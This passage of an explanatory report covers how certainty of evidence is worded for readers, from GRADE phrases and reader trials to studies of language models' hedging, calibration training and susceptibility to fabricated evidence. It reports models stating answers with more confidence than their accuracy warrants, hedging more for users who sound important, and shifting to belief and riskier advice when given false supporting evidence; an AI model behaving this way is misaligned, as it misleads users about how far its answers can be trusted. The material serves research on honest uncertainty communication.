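- **Publication bias:** unfavourable studies may be missing, as they would be if the laboratory sent only its failures.

The fifth, inconsistency, means that studies disagree, so it can't apply to a single memo. None of the five covers forgery, because GRADE was designed for research that reviewers accept as genuine. An AI system that borrowed the scale would have to assess authenticity separately.

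Santesso, Glenton and colleagues (2019), in *GRADE guidelines 26*, provide standard sentences that combine the size of an effect with its certainty. For a treatment that reduces infections, the main forms are:

| Certainty | What it means | Wording |
|---|---|---|
| High | The true effect is close to the estimate | "reduces infections" |
| Moderate | It is likely to be close, but could be substantially different | "probably reduces infections" |
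| Low | It may be substantially different | "may reduce infections" |
| Very low | The estimate is very uncertain | "the evidence is very uncertain" |

Workshops with 80 people and a survey of 110 tested whether people found the statements acceptable, not whether readers understood them. Consistent wording helps people who read many reviews, and Cochrane Kidney and Transplant's *Reporting results in CKT reviews* (2017) likewise recommends similar words for similar levels of certainty. But someone who reads only one review can't learn what the words mean from repeated use.

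The code uses ordinary probability words to describe the quality of evidence. "Probably" means that the evidence is of moderate quality, but a newcomer will take it to mean a chance of about 70%. "May" is worse because it has a third reading. Suppose excellent trials have established that a treatment cuts the infection rate from 10% to 5%. It prevents an infection in only 5 of every 100 people who take it, so a doctor could truthfully tell any patient that it "may" help. A reader who sees "may reduce infections" can't tell whether the research is weak or the treatment helps only some people.

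### Whether readers notice "may"

A German trial suggests that many readers don't notice this code. In *Communicating Uncertainty in Written Consumer Health Information to the Public*, Büchter, Betsch and colleagues (2020) asked people to imagine having tinnitus and to read about an invented drug, Oroxil. The trial analysed answers from 1,633 people. One group read, in German, "Studies show that Oroxil can reduce tinnitus", and another read "Studies indicate that Oroxil may reduce tinnitus".

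The two groups gave nearly the same answers, although the second group's sentence should have left readers less sure. In the first group, 15% considered the benefit "proven", compared with 11% in the second, a difference that could be due to chance. About half of each group thought the drug would possibly help. Intention to take it averaged 3.32 in the first group and 3.26 in the second on a five-point scale.

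Other versions gave a reason for the doubt, for example that the studies were small or that the manufacturer hadn't published all of them. No single reason clearly changed how effective people thought the drug was. Of those who read three reasons, 47% thought it would possibly help, compared with 56% of those who read two. But the group with three reasons didn't differ reliably from the group with one, so this isn't good evidence that more reasons make people more doubtful.

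The 15% is the most revealing figure because it means that most people who read that studies "show" an effect still didn't consider it proven. Büchter and colleagues suspect that readers confused how many patients the drug helps, which the text gave in numbers, with how good the evidence is. Someone who reads that the drug helps only some patients may answer "possibly" whatever the quality of the studies. The word "may" can cause the same confusion of direct and indirect uncertainty. The caveats also came after the claim, and Büchter and colleagues think that a warning before it might have had more effect.

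Doctors don't necessarily do better with such hedges. In an earlier trial, neither "might" nor "suggest" was clearly better at conveying the strength of a recommendation.

### Saying outright how sure the researchers are

Holst, Woloshin and colleagues (2025), in *Alternative Presentations of Overall and Statistical Uncertainty*, tested more explicit statements in parallel trials in the United States and Norway. Participants who didn't normally wear glasses read a summary of a real study that had found a small and uncertain benefit from wearing glasses to protect against COVID-19. One version expressed the certainty of the evidence in GRADE's language, one used plain phrases such as "not very confident", and one had no explicit statement.

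The researchers then asked how sure the reader was about the effect. The answer they counted as correct was "mixed but more unsure than sure". They also asked whether people agreed that not enough is known to be sure. These are the results for summaries without a margin of error:

| Share answering as intended | No explicit statement | GRADE language | Plain language |
|---|---|---|---|
| How sure: United States | 21% | 33% | 37% |
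| How sure: Norway | 42% | 42% | 53% |
| Not enough is known: United States | 67% | 80% | 89% |
| Not enough is known: Norway | 81% | 79% | 82% |

With both countries combined, plain language did better on both questions than no statement did, while the results for GRADE's language were inconclusive. This doesn't show that plain language works better than GRADE's. The differences between the plain-language and GRADE columns are small for groups of 70 to 100 people. The researchers had also excluded a quarter of the American participants, for reasons such as failing attention checks.

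Even with the best version, about half of the Norwegians and most of the Americans answered the first question wrong. The marking was strict, though, because "very unsure" counted as wrong even though people who chose it had understood that the evidence was weak and had only overestimated how weak. The second question is easier, and nearly nine in ten Americans got it right with plain language, so readers can evidently learn that the evidence is insufficient without learning how insufficient it is.

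A hedge can also change meaning in translation. The official Norwegian for "may reduce" means roughly "can possibly reduce". Holst and colleagues think this may be why 81% of Norwegian participants agreed that not enough was known, even when they were not told so explicitly.

Adding a margin of error to the plain version made people too doubtful. Correct answers to the first question fell from 37% to 28% in the United States and from 53% to 37% in Norway, mainly because more people said they were "very unsure". Only about 27% of those who saw a margin of error understood what it meant. The summary had already given one reason for doubt, and readers may have taken the margin as a second.

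Explaining what the doubt implies may work better than giving a grade. Büchter and colleagues cite a randomised trial in which summaries for new drugs explained why certain kinds of evidence, such as a change in a blood test, might not mean that patients get better. The explanations changed people's choice of drug by 12 and 19 percentage points.

### Labels of high and low quality

A separate label is harder to overlook than a hedge inside a sentence. Schneider, Freeman and colleagues (2021), in *The effects of quality of evidence communication*, tested such labels on 2,140 Americans in two randomised experiments. Participants saw a graphic about eye protection and COVID-19, in which the chance of infection or transmission was 16% without protection and 5.5% with it. The numbers were always the same, but the graphic labelled the quality of the evidence as either high or low. In the second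 experiment, some participants saw no rating.

People then rated the trustworthiness of the information, the effectiveness of eye protection and their own likelihood of wearing it, each from 1 to 7. The second experiment produced these averages:

| | Low quality | No label | High quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust in the information | 4.07 | 4.48 | 4.68 |
| Perceived effectiveness | 4.11 | 4.45 | 4.65 |
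| Intention to wear eye protection | 3.48 | 3.55 | 3.72 |

The "low" label reduced trust and perceived effectiveness compared with either the "high" label or no label. The "high" label made no statistically significant difference compared with no label, and Schneider and colleagues conclude that people treat unlabelled evidence as if it were of high quality. The averages support a weaker conclusion. On both measures, the unlabelled graphic scored about two-thirds of the way from "low" to "high", so people treated it more like high-quality evidence than low-quality evidence, but perhaps not as equal to high-quality evidence. Büchter and colleagues mention interviews in which women using a medical decision aid assumed that anything presented with numbers and graphs was based on adequate research.

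If an AI system repeats the memo's finding without comment, the pharmacist will probably trust the memo more than if it were labeled "low quality".

The effect on intentions was weaker. In the first experiment, the average was 3.47 with the "low" label and 3.85 with the "high" one, a small but statistically significant difference. In the second, the gap was 0.24 points and could have been due to chance. The two results are compatible with a single small effect. In the first experiment, labelling the "certainty" of the evidence instead of its "quality" made no difference to any of the three ratings, though people found "quality" slightly easier to understand.

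Schneider and colleagues' labels had clear effects, while the Oroxil hedges had almost none. This may be because readers notice a separate rating containing the word "low" more than a change from "show" to "indicate". But the experiments also differed in country, topic and questions, and no trial has directly compared the two kinds of wording.

### Whether admitting weak evidence costs trust

Many scientists and officials fear that admitting uncertainty will make people think them incompetent and trust them less. Van der Bles and colleagues contrast this fear with the philosopher Onora O'Neill's view that openness can build trust. Schneider and colleagues found that trust fell when a label told readers the evidence was poor. This doesn't show that readers thought less of whoever had been honest about the evidence, because readers were mainly asked how trustworthy, accurate and reliable the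 information was. A sensible reader should rate information lower on learning that the evidence behind it is poor, so the fall in trust may show that the label worked.

For *Transparent communication of evidence does not undermine public trust in evidence* (2022), Kerr, Schneider and colleagues recruited 2,928 British adults in April 2021 who hadn't yet had a COVID-19 vaccine. One group read a persuasive text, adapted from the National Health Service's website, that called the vaccines safe and effective. Another read a balanced version that also described side effects, uncertainties and the quality of the evidence.

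Trust in the information averaged 5.28 out of 7 for the persuasive text and 5.39 for the balanced one. Trust in its producers averaged 5.16 and 5.28, respectively. Neither difference was statistically significant, and a further analysis gave moderate support for there being no difference. However, people who doubted the vaccines trusted the balanced text and its producers more. Only the most enthusiastic readers, about one in seven, trusted the persuasive text slightly more. In a second experiment, about nuclear power, readers trusted the balanced text more overall.

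Kerr and colleagues summarise mixed findings from earlier studies on how expressing uncertainty affects trust. Most studies found that giving a numerical range around an estimate did not reduce trust. Some found that trust in the source fell when the range was very wide, or when the text mentioned "some uncertainty" without giving a number. When scientists disclosed the limits of their own research in news or online reports, their credibility rose in some studies and stayed the same in others. In Holst and colleagues' Norwegian trial, a margin of error beside a statement of uncertainty made the summary seem less trustworthy, but the corresponding drop in the American trial was smaller and could have been due to chance.

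An institution that explains its doubts specifically seems to risk little, at least with readers who aren't already on its side. One weakness in the evidence is that Kerr and colleagues' balanced texts differed from the persuasive ones in several ways, including a fairer account of the drawbacks and corrections of common misunderstandings. Readers may have liked those features enough to offset some loss of trust caused by the admitted uncertainty.

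The trials also measured trust within minutes of reading. The strongest argument for candour is that readers lose trust later if a confident claim turns out to be wrong, as the British dossier's claims about Iraqi weapons did. An experiment that shows readers one message, and never tells them whether it was right, can't measure that later loss, so it may make candour look more damaging to trust than it is.

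### Trust is not the same as a decision

A change in trust does not necessarily change what people do. In Kerr and colleagues' first experiment, the two vaccine texts led to similar intentions to get vaccinated. In the second, people who read the persuasive text supported nuclear power more strongly, although they trusted the text less. A writer who judged the texts by their effect on support would therefore choose the one readers trusted less.

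In Schneider and colleagues' first experiment, the "low" label's effect on intentions disappeared once they allowed for its effect on trust, as you would expect if people act on what they trust. But the experiment didn't vary trust independently, so people who already believed in eye protection may have given high ratings for both trust and intentions.

*No evidence for causal effects of trust in science on intentions*, published in December 2025, reports an experiment that manipulated trust in science among about 1,700 people. Average trust was 5.0 in one group and 4.3 in the other. The more trusting group had no higher intentions to keep a distance from others or wash their hands, and slightly lower intentions to get vaccinated, at 4.9 compared with 5.3. This doesn't refute Schneider and colleagues' explanation, because trust in science generally is different from trust in one graphic,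 but it is a reason to measure decisions directly rather than infer them from trust.

Decisions are a poor measure of understanding. In Holst and colleagues' Norwegian trial, 23% of those who read no explicit statement of uncertainty said they would probably wear glasses, or recommend them, during a surge of infections. Three of the four more explicit versions lowered this share by 14 to 19 percentage points. In the United States, an explicit statement together with a margin of error lowered it from 36% by about 21 points. It seems natural to be less keen on a measure after learning that it may not work, but someone with a spare pair of glasses could understand the evidence perfectly and still wear them, because doing so is almost no trouble.

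Similarly, holding back one batch for a day may cause little trouble, in which case even a weak memo justifies it, and a pharmacist who does so hasn't necessarily overrated the memo. To find out whether a warning about the memo had worked, a researcher would have to ask what the pharmacist now believes about the memo and the batch, and then see whether the pharmacist rings the laboratory. Of these trials, Holst and colleagues' came closest to observing such a check. Its summaries explained the reasons for doubt under a tab marked "Keep in mind", but the researchers didn't record how many people opened the tab.

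## Measurements of how language models use probability words

Readers can misjudge the word "likely" in more ways when a language model writes it than when a person does. The model may assign an unusual probability to the word, it may use the word when its own uncertainty doesn't warrant it, and readers may interpret the word differently from the way the model uses it. Researchers have measured all three problems, and a model can do well on one and badly on another. For example, a model might answer "70%" when asked what "likely" means, yet attach "likely" to answers that are right one time in three.

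Nearly all of these measurements concern a model's doubt about its own answers to quiz questions, such as who directed a film. The pharmacist needs a model to express doubt about a memo somebody else wrote, and few of these studies examine that task.

### The number a model attaches to a word

In *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?*, Petridis, Pelechrinis and Obradovic gave 11 phrases, from "impossible" to "certain", to 19 models. These included OpenAI models from GPT-4o to GPT-5.5, three Claude 4.5 models from Anthropic, and smaller open models from Google, Meta, Mistral and Alibaba. Each model had to reply to each phrase ten times with a whole number from 0 to 100. The researchers compared the averages with Mosteller and Youtz's synthesis of human surveys.

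The models put the phrases in the same order as people did, and almost always gave the expected numbers for "impossible", "even chance" and "certain". They gave most other phrases somewhat higher numbers than people did. The biggest difference was for "possible", which averaged about 51% among the models and 37% among people. The numbers for "possible" also varied the most from model to model.

The upward shift may come partly from the age of the human surveys. The averages for "likely" and "unlikely" add up to 85% in Mosteller and Youtz's synthesis, 92% in Kucharski's 2026 quiz and about 96% among the models, so comparing the models with recent readers removes most of the difference for this pair. Most of the difference remains for "probable" and "improbable", which add up to 84%, 85% and 91% in the same three sources.

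Petridis and colleagues found only weak evidence for the systematic upward bias for negative words that their abstract reports. The models inflated "unlikely" and "improbable" more than "likely" and "probable", by 2.1 percentage points on average. That result was borderline statistically significant, the median model's difference was only 0.9 points, and there was no significant difference when the models also had to explain their answers. The researchers call the asymmetry suggestive. Even if it is real, it is small compared with the 15 points by which two human readers' interpretations of "likely" typically differ.

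Asking for an explanation made most models' answers steadier but increased the differences between models. It also produced some strange errors. In one trial, gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI, gave "almost certain" a probability of 1% because its explanation was about how rarely anyone would type the text of the question.

The researchers also gave each model a random probability, asked for a word to describe it, and then asked separately what number the word stood for. A model that always answered 50 would be wrong by 25 points on average. GPT-5.5 was wrong by 4.5 points, Claude Opus 4.5 by 6.6 and the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 by 15.0. Some error is unavoidable, because a model has fewer words than there are numbers. GPT-5.4 answered with only nine different numbers, so its average error had to be at least 2.8 points, and it was actually 5.0. Four small models were wrong by more than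 25 points, and the answers of one of them, Mistral 7B, could have been due to chance.

These results apply to phrases on their own. In 2024, Belém and colleagues tested phrases attached to statements by asking models how probable a speaker thought something was. According to Petridis and colleagues, the models gave the same phrase a higher number when they treated the statement as true than when they treated it as false. People showed the same bias, but much less strongly. The finding is about older models, but it is relevant to any system that summarises documents. If a laboratory wrote that contamination was "unlikely", and the model's training data suggested that such contamination was common, the model might overstate how worried the laboratory was.

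### Estimating a model's own uncertainty

To judge whether a hedge matches a model's uncertainty, researchers need to measure that uncertainty independently of the hedge. They mostly use token probabilities or repeated sampling.

A language model writes in tokens, which are words or parts of words, and calculates a probability for every token that could come next. On a multiple-choice question, researchers look up the probabilities of the letters A to D and rescale them to add up to 100%. If the original probabilities were 45%, 3%, 1% and 1%, the model's confidence in A would be 90%. The method is less suitable for free text, where the probability of a token also depends on style. For example, a model could give nearly all its probability to answers that name Woody Allen as a film's director, but divide it among several phrasings. Companies also often hide these probabilities.

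Repeated sampling measures a model's confidence by asking it the same question several times and counting how often the answers agree. If seven of ten answers name the same director, the model's confidence in that name is 70%. For free text, a second model checks whether each new answer contradicts the original one, so "1961" and "August 4, 1961" count as agreement. The method works with any model but requires many calls. Agreement doesn't show that an answer is correct, because a model can make the same mistake every time.

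Terranova, Birch and Ross (2026), in *Internal, Verbalised, and Perceived Confidence in Multilingual LLMs*, compared confidence estimated from token probabilities and repeated sampling with confidence that models expressed as hedges or percentages. They tested 23 open models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. Their main measure was expected calibration error. To calculate it, researchers group answers by confidence, find the gap between average confidence and the share of right answers in each group, and average the gaps, giving larger groups more weight. On multiple-choice questions, token probabilities had the smallest error, followed by repeated sampling, hedges, and finally percentages written by the models.

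Terranova and colleagues tested fewer models on open questions. On these, hedges had an error of 0.49, slightly better than the 0.54 for token probabilities. Both are very poor, since an error of 0.5 means that confidence differs from the true success rate by half the scale.

A model's "own uncertainty" also depends on how it is measured. *Quantifying Faithful Confidence Expression in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) applied three estimation methods to the same text from models that write out their reasoning, and the methods gave different results for how well the wording matched the uncertainty. The models may have no single level of confidence for their words to express.

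### Hedging in the right places

By default, language models hedge too little. Ulmer and colleagues cite a March 2025 test in which the Columbia Journalism Review asked chatbots to identify news articles from excerpts. ChatGPT was wrong 67% of the time but hedged only 7.5% of its replies. Training is probably one cause. Companies tune models with a reward model, a system that predicts which answers people prefer, and Ulmer and colleagues cite earlier findings that reward models score plain statements above hedged ones.

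Telling a model to hedge when it is uncertain can make its expressed confidence much more reliable. In *Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?*, Tao, Yeh and colleagues (2025) asked models including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4, Llama 4 and Qwen3 factual questions, and converted each hedge into the number an average human rater would give it. On a set of hard questions, the instruction cut Claude Sonnet 4's calibration error from 0.54 to 0.20. The chance that one of its right answers sounded more confident than one of its wrong answers rose from 62% to 82%, where random guessing would give 50%. GPT-5 hardly changed on either measure. Across the models, hedges written on request were about as informative as repeated sampling.

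Tao and colleagues varied how long GPT-5 reasoned and found that its hedges matched the correctness of its answers better when it reasoned longer. A later study, *Quantifying Faithful Confidence Expression in Large Reasoning Models*, compared different models and found that reasoning training alone didn't bring their wording closer to their own uncertainty. The studies measured different things, so their results don't necessarily conflict.

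How much models hedge also depends on the role they are playing. Ulmer and colleagues asked six commercial models, including GPT-4o mini and Claude 3.5 Haiku, 250 trivia questions and had them play roles such as an employee answering a boss. As a citizen addressing a monarch, the models almost always expressed uncertainty, often in both words and numbers. With no role, most models used only words, only numbers, or neither. How well their expressed uncertainty matched their accuracy also changed sharply from role to role, although the questions were the same. An AI system might therefore hedge more about a memo because the user sounds important.

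#### Values learned from right and wrong answers

Another approach is to work out from a model's record what its hedges are worth. Duan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *"very likely" Means "uncertain"?*, collected hedged answers to questions with known solutions, then calculated the value for each phrase that best predicted which answers were right. For GPT-4o on a set of science questions, the results included these:

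| Phrase | Human value | Value learned for GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Absolutely certain | 92% | 100% |
| I think | 63% | 71% |
| Almost certain | 92% | 68% |
| Very likely | 85% | 36% |
| Likely | 66% | 0% |

This result is compatible with the finding that models attach roughly human numbers to probability words, because the two studies measured different things. The learned values reflect how often answers containing a phrase were correct, not what GPT-4o would reply if asked what "likely" means. In the round-trip test, the same model's error was only 7 points. A model can interpret "very likely" much as people do and still use it for answers that are mostly wrong.

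The individual figures may also be unreliable. The 0% for "likely" probably rests on very few answers. "Very likely", "can" and "reasonable to assume" all received exactly the same value, which suggests there was little data on any of them. The method also pulls similarly spelled phrases towards the same value, which makes sense for "likely" and "very likely" but not for "likely" and "unlikely".

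How well each set of values predicted right answers is better evidence. The human values did better than chance in seven of eight combinations of model and question set, so the hedges carried some of their ordinary meaning. The exception was GPT-4o on school mathematics, where a right answer outranked a wrong one only 41% of the time with the human values, compared with about 60% with the learned values.

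#### A private vocabulary

If a model used "perhaps" in an unusual but consistent way, for example whenever its confidence was about 80%, readers could learn what it meant by the word. Liu and Cohan (2026), in *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?*, tested 13 models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, for this kind of consistency on 11 sets of questions. They used repeated sampling to find the average confidence that accompanied each phrase, then checked how well that average predicted the model's confidence the next time it used the phrase.

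Within one set of questions, the prediction was wrong by 8 to 16 points across models. Applied to a different set, it was wrong by 12 to 29 points, with the error for GPT-5 rising from 11 to 26. The order of the phrases seemed more stable, but much of that stability came from sentences with no hedge. When Liu and Cohan left those out, the correlation between rankings on different question sets fell from 0.88 to 0.27 for Qwen3-32B. A pharmacist who had learned how reliable a model's "probably" was on questions about dosage therefore couldn't assume it was equally reliable on questions about paperwork.

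### Training models to hedge faithfully

Researchers call a hedge faithful if it matches the model's own confidence, whether or not the answer is right. They score a statement as 1 minus the gap between how confident it sounds and how confident the model is, as measured by repeated sampling. A statement that sounds completely certain scores 0.3 if 30% of the sampled answers are consistent with it. To stop easy questions from dominating, researchers average the scores within each of ten confidence bands, then average across the bands. A model that always sounds certain gets about 0.5, because its score in each band equals its confidence there. According to *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (2026), the best current models typically score between 0.5 and 0.7.

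Eikema, Ilia and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty*, introduced a method called Faithful Uncertainty Tuning. It works as follows:

1. The model answers each training question ten times.
2. For each answer, a second program counts how many of the other nine don't contradict it.
3. A fixed table, based on Vogel and colleagues' synthesis of human surveys, turns that share into a hedge. Seven out of nine (78%) becomes "quite likely", and two out of nine (22%) becomes "unlikely".
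4. Another language model works the hedge into the answer.
5. The original model trains on the hedged answers until it can produce a suitable hedge in a single reply.

The method doesn't require correct answers, because it teaches the model to report its uncertainty and doesn't teach it new facts. Uncommon answers stay in the training data with wording that signals low confidence, so the model's preferences among answers should hardly change.

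The faithfulness scores of three small open models rose well beyond what an instruction to hedge had achieved:

| Model | Plain question | Asked to hedge | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tülu 3 8B | 0.52 | 0.59 | 0.71 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 0.53 | 0.55 | 0.79 |
| OLMo 2 13B | 0.52 | 0.58 | 0.78 |

OLMo 2 13B was only 0.4 to 3.3 percentage points less accurate on two sets of questions that it hadn't trained on.

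An answer can faithfully express a model's confidence and still mislead readers. When asked who directed *Two of Us*, the trained OLMo 2 13B replied that it was "unlikely" that Bryan Elsley did. On the main set of questions, "impossible" and "almost impossible" made up over half of the model's hedges. Someone who asks who directed a film and reads that it is "almost impossible" that a certain person did will take this as a denial, when that person is the model's best guess. "I don't know, and my best guess has perhaps one chance in ten of being right" would express the same confidence without misleading anyone.

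The faithfulness score doesn't reflect this problem, because it compares the hedge with the researchers' table and not with what a reader understood. Eikema and colleagues also trained the model on a different set of hedges, including "maybe" and "good chance", and adjusted the scoring to match. The score was then 0.80 instead of 0.78. They reasonably take this as a sign that the method doesn't depend on particular words, but it also means that a high score doesn't show which words readers would understand best.

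Hedges that match a model's own confidence don't help when the model is confidently wrong. Tao and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B in a similar way, to hedge according to how often its sampled answers agreed, and then checked its hedges against whether its answers were correct. The calibration error fell from 0.44 to 0.28 on one set of questions but only from 0.78 to 0.76 on a harder one.

Liu, Caciularu and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning with Metacognitive Feedback Elicits Faithful Uncertainty Expression in LLMs*, object that training on fixed hedges produces repetitive, unnatural sentences. They first train the model to state its confidence in each sentence as a number, rewarding numbers that match its sampled confidence. Answers that do well earn extra reward if the model also correctly predicted how faithful its numbers would be. A second model then turns the numbers into hedges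 that suit the audience. Liu and colleagues report higher faithfulness than any earlier method, with no loss of accuracy, and human judges preferred the wording to that of the strongest rival in 96% of comparisons on average. Because the number is produced before the hedge, the system could also show readers the number itself, which would help if they interpret words like "likely" differently.

### How people read the hedges that models write

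Most surveys of probability words use short phrases that researchers chose, but chatbots write things like "if memory serves" and "I'm under the impression that". Terranova and colleagues collected ratings of such sentences in seven languages. GPT-5 mini wrote answers to factual questions at four levels of confidence, and native speakers rated 80 answers in each language by giving the lowest and highest probability that the AI seemed to assign to its answer being correct. The researchers recruited ten raters per language and excluded those who failed attention checks.

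| Language | Raters kept | Average lower limit | Average upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Italian | 10 | 47% | 69% |
| Chinese | 8 | 41% | 66% |
| Hindi | 7 | 39% | 68% |
| English | 10 | 39% | 61% |
| French | 10 | 37% | 63% |
| German | 10 | 37% | 61% |
| Japanese | 9 | 34% | 60% |

The languages differed most at the two ends of the scale. Italian and Hindi speakers gave the highest numbers to the least confident sentences, and Japanese speakers gave the lowest numbers to the most confident ones. Terranova and colleagues think this confirms cultural and linguistic differences, and other research suggests that Japanese speakers soften statements to avoid sounding too assertive.

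The ratings can't establish that much. Each language had at most ten raters, who each rated every sentence, so two or three generous raters could have produced the Italian result. GPT-5 mini also wrote the sentences separately in each language, so its least confident Italian may be more confident than its least confident German. The attention checks excluded people who gave a low number to a confident sentence or a high number to a doubtful one. This removes careless raters, but it may also remove careful raters who read hedges in an unusual way. Three of the ten Hindi speakers were excluded by these checks. Even with these limits, it is unsafe to assume that a hedge keeps its strength in translation.

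Tao and colleagues assembled a larger collection, all in English, for their benchmark. They had GPT-5, Grok-3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro write answers at five levels of confidence, and five online workers rated each of 10,000 answers from 0 to 100. Of the 50,000 ratings, the researchers kept 12,762. They discarded any rating more than one standard deviation from the average that a group of reliable workers had given to answers at the same level, then kept the 1,622 answers that still had at least three ratings. The remaining ratings are useful for estimating how an average reader takes a sentence, but not how far readers agree, because the filtering removed most of the disagreement. Tao and colleagues acknowledge that both 30% and 70% would be reasonable readings of "I believe the answer is apple".

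The benchmark also gives some idea of how well models can predict how readers will interpret their hedges. GPT-5's estimates of the average human rating were typically off by about 14 points, while those of a much smaller model trained on other human ratings were off by about 7. A system that checks its wording before sending it would therefore do better with a model trained for the purpose.

### Uncertainty in material that someone supplies

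Repeated sampling can't show how far the pharmacist should trust the memo. Suppose a model outputs "the memo is genuine" in nine of ten samples, although the evidence supports only about 50%. Faithful Uncertainty Tuning would train it to describe the memo as "very likely" genuine. The nine matching answers show that the model is consistent, but they provide no information about the letterhead. A model that answered "about 50%" all ten times would be completely consistent, and its wording should still convey doubt.

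*Consistent but Miscalibrated* (Cerda-Mardini, Chandar and Madathil, 2026) tested how nine models describe uncertainty. Each prompt contained 100 probabilities of the kind a forecasting program might produce for an event such as a flood or a cancer diagnosis. The model had to choose one of seven phrases for how likely the event was, from "exceptionally unlikely" to "virtually certain", and one of seven for how uncertain the prediction was, from "completely certain" to "completely uncertain". Intelligence analysts make a similar distinction between likelihood and confidence.

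The researchers scored each model from 0 to 1 on how regularly its stronger words went with larger quantities, and deducted points for words it never used. GPT-5.4 scored 0.96 for likelihood. It chose the same phrase every time it saw the same numbers, and its choices were on average within 8 points of the meanings that experts assign to the phrases. The next best model, Qwen3-32B, scored 0.78, and most of the others, which were smaller, did much worse. For uncertainty, GPT-5.4 scored only 0.37 and no model exceeded 0.40. The models mostly chose "somewhat certain" or "somewhat uncertain", regardless of the numbers.

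The test of uncertainty was harsher than it looks. Even the most uncertain sets of probabilities had a standard deviation of at most about 7 percentage points, so a careful person, too, might have called nearly all of them "somewhat certain". The scoring also relied on a hidden setting that only partly determined how spread out the numbers were. When Cerda-Mardini and colleagues scored the same choices against the spread itself, GPT-5.4's score rose to 0.57. That is still far below its score for likelihood, which suggests that a model's description of how well founded an estimate is should be trusted less than its description of how probable the event is.

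The prompts presented the probabilities as the output of a prediction system and gave the models no reason to question them. If someone had invented the figures, the models would have had no other information to check them against, and "very likely" would have looked the same.

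## Tests of language models given false or doubtful evidence

Careful wording helps the pharmacist only if the model doubts the memo as much as it should and includes that doubt in its reply. Researchers have tested both steps by giving models false material. Developers' guidelines describe what the models are supposed to do.

### What developers ask for

OpenAI and Anthropic each publish a document on how their models should behave and use it in training. Anthropic's *Claude’s Constitution* (2026) asks Claude to be "calibrated", which includes not conveying beliefs "with more or less confidence than it actually has". It also asks Claude to use judgment about documents, search results and other material that people give it. Claude may reasonably trust an established programming tool unless there is clear evidence that the tool is faulty, but should be sceptical of content from unreliable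 websites. The pharmacist's memo falls between these two examples.

In other passages, Anthropic warns against "wishy-washy" replies, unnecessary caveats, and needless suggestions that the user has bad intentions. A warning about forgery could easily sound like such a suggestion if the user wrote the document.

The constitution's passages on honesty and on unreliable material rule out creating a false impression through "technically true statements" or "misleading implicature". By that standard, Claude shouldn't call the memo "unlikely to be genuine" if it knows that readers will take this as advice to ignore the memo. But the standard is hard to apply without knowing how readers interpret such phrases, and the passages contain neither a list of approved hedges nor a table defining them, like the one American intelligence analysts use.

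OpenAI's Model Spec ranks its principles by how easily other instructions can override them. According to thezvi's *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, the February 2025 version put "Do not lie" at the user level and "Express uncertainty" at the lower guideline level. The October version of OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) says that customization should never override principles above the guideline level. If "Express uncertainty" was still at the guideline level in that version, a user who asked for a confident style might get fewer warnings about doubtful material.

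OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* list an update to the document on 18 August 2026 that clarifies how assistants should handle false or unsupported premises and adds a section called "Be clear about capabilities and limits". The summary doesn't mention any set phrases. Like Anthropic, OpenAI is trying to avoid both too much hedging and too little. The same notes describe a March 2026 change to GPT-5.3 Instant meant to reduce both unnecessary caveats and "overly declarative phrasing".

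Neither company presents its guidelines as a description of how its models already behave. In March 2026 OpenAI called the Model Spec partly "a target for where we want model behavior to go". Anthropic likewise warns on the web page for *Claude's Constitution* that Claude's behaviour might not always match the document's ideals.

### False news with convincing evidence

In *The Facade of Truth*, Wan, Wu and colleagues (2026) measured how much false evidence changes a model's judgment. Their test, MisBelief, contains 4,800 false claims based on real news articles about eight subjects, including health, technology and sport. A third of the claims are plain falsehoods, a third mix true and invented details, and a third are subtle distortions. Models rated each claim from 1 ("strongly disbelieve") to 5 ("strongly believe"), either alone or with fabricated evidence supporting it, such as an invented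 expert statement.

The researchers count seven models, but one of them, Alibaba's Qwen-turbo, appears twice because they tested it with and without step-by-step reasoning. The others are GPT-5, GPT-3.5-turbo and three open models. GPT-5's average ratings were:

| False claims | Claim alone | With false evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Easy to reject | 1.19 | 2.86 |
| Medium | 1.70 | 3.65 |
| Hard to reject | 1.94 | 3.91 |
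| Easy, health only | 1.07 | 2.34 |
| Hard, health only | 1.67 | 3.21 |
| Hard, sport only | 2.17 | 4.08 |

On the hard claims, GPT-5 went from disbelief to something close to "believe". It was more resistant on health than on sport, but its average for hard health claims still ended above the midpoint of the scale.

Across all the models and difficulty levels, ratings rose by an average of about 1.6 points on a scale from 1 to 5. This is clearer than saying that they rose by 93% on average, because the percentage depends on how the answers are numbered. GPT-5's ratings of hard claims roughly doubled, but they would have tripled if the same five answers had been numbered 0 to 4.

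False evidence also changed the models' advice. Wan and colleagues asked 800 questions, such as "Do I need to get vaccinated?", with and without false evidence. They write in their introduction that riskier advice replaced cautious advice, such as waiting for confirmation, in 29% of cases. In their results section, they report only that 29% of GPT-5's suggestions changed and that riskier advice frequently replaced cautious advice. The 29% is therefore best treated as an upper limit on how often GPT-5's advice became riskier. For Qwen2.5-72B, an open model from Alibaba, 38% of suggestions changed. False evidence may not have caused all of these changes, because a model can also give different advice when asked the same question twice.

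### How much of the rise was a mistake

Wan and colleagues' own check on the evidence suggests that some of the rise in ratings was reasonable, though they treat it as a failure. They asked experts to rate the credibility of the fabricated evidence, also from 1 to 5. The average was 3.79, and the experts judged 89.5% of the items credible. If experts find a document believable, a model with only that document to go on should usually become more inclined to believe its claims. Similarly, the pharmacist's memo raised the chance of a bad batch from 30% to 55% even though it was about as likely to be forged as genuine.

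GPT-5's rating of the hard claims fell slightly, from 1.94 to 1.72, when the false evidence was cruder. Poor support apparently counted against a claim, as it does for people who expect to be given the best evidence available.

The results on the easy claims are stronger evidence against the models. These claims contradict facts that a model should already know, so a model given evidence for them should doubt the evidence. GPT-5 still moved from 1.19, almost complete rejection, to 2.86, which is close to neutral. The pharmacist, by comparison, should doubt a report that insulin cures colds, however professional it looks.

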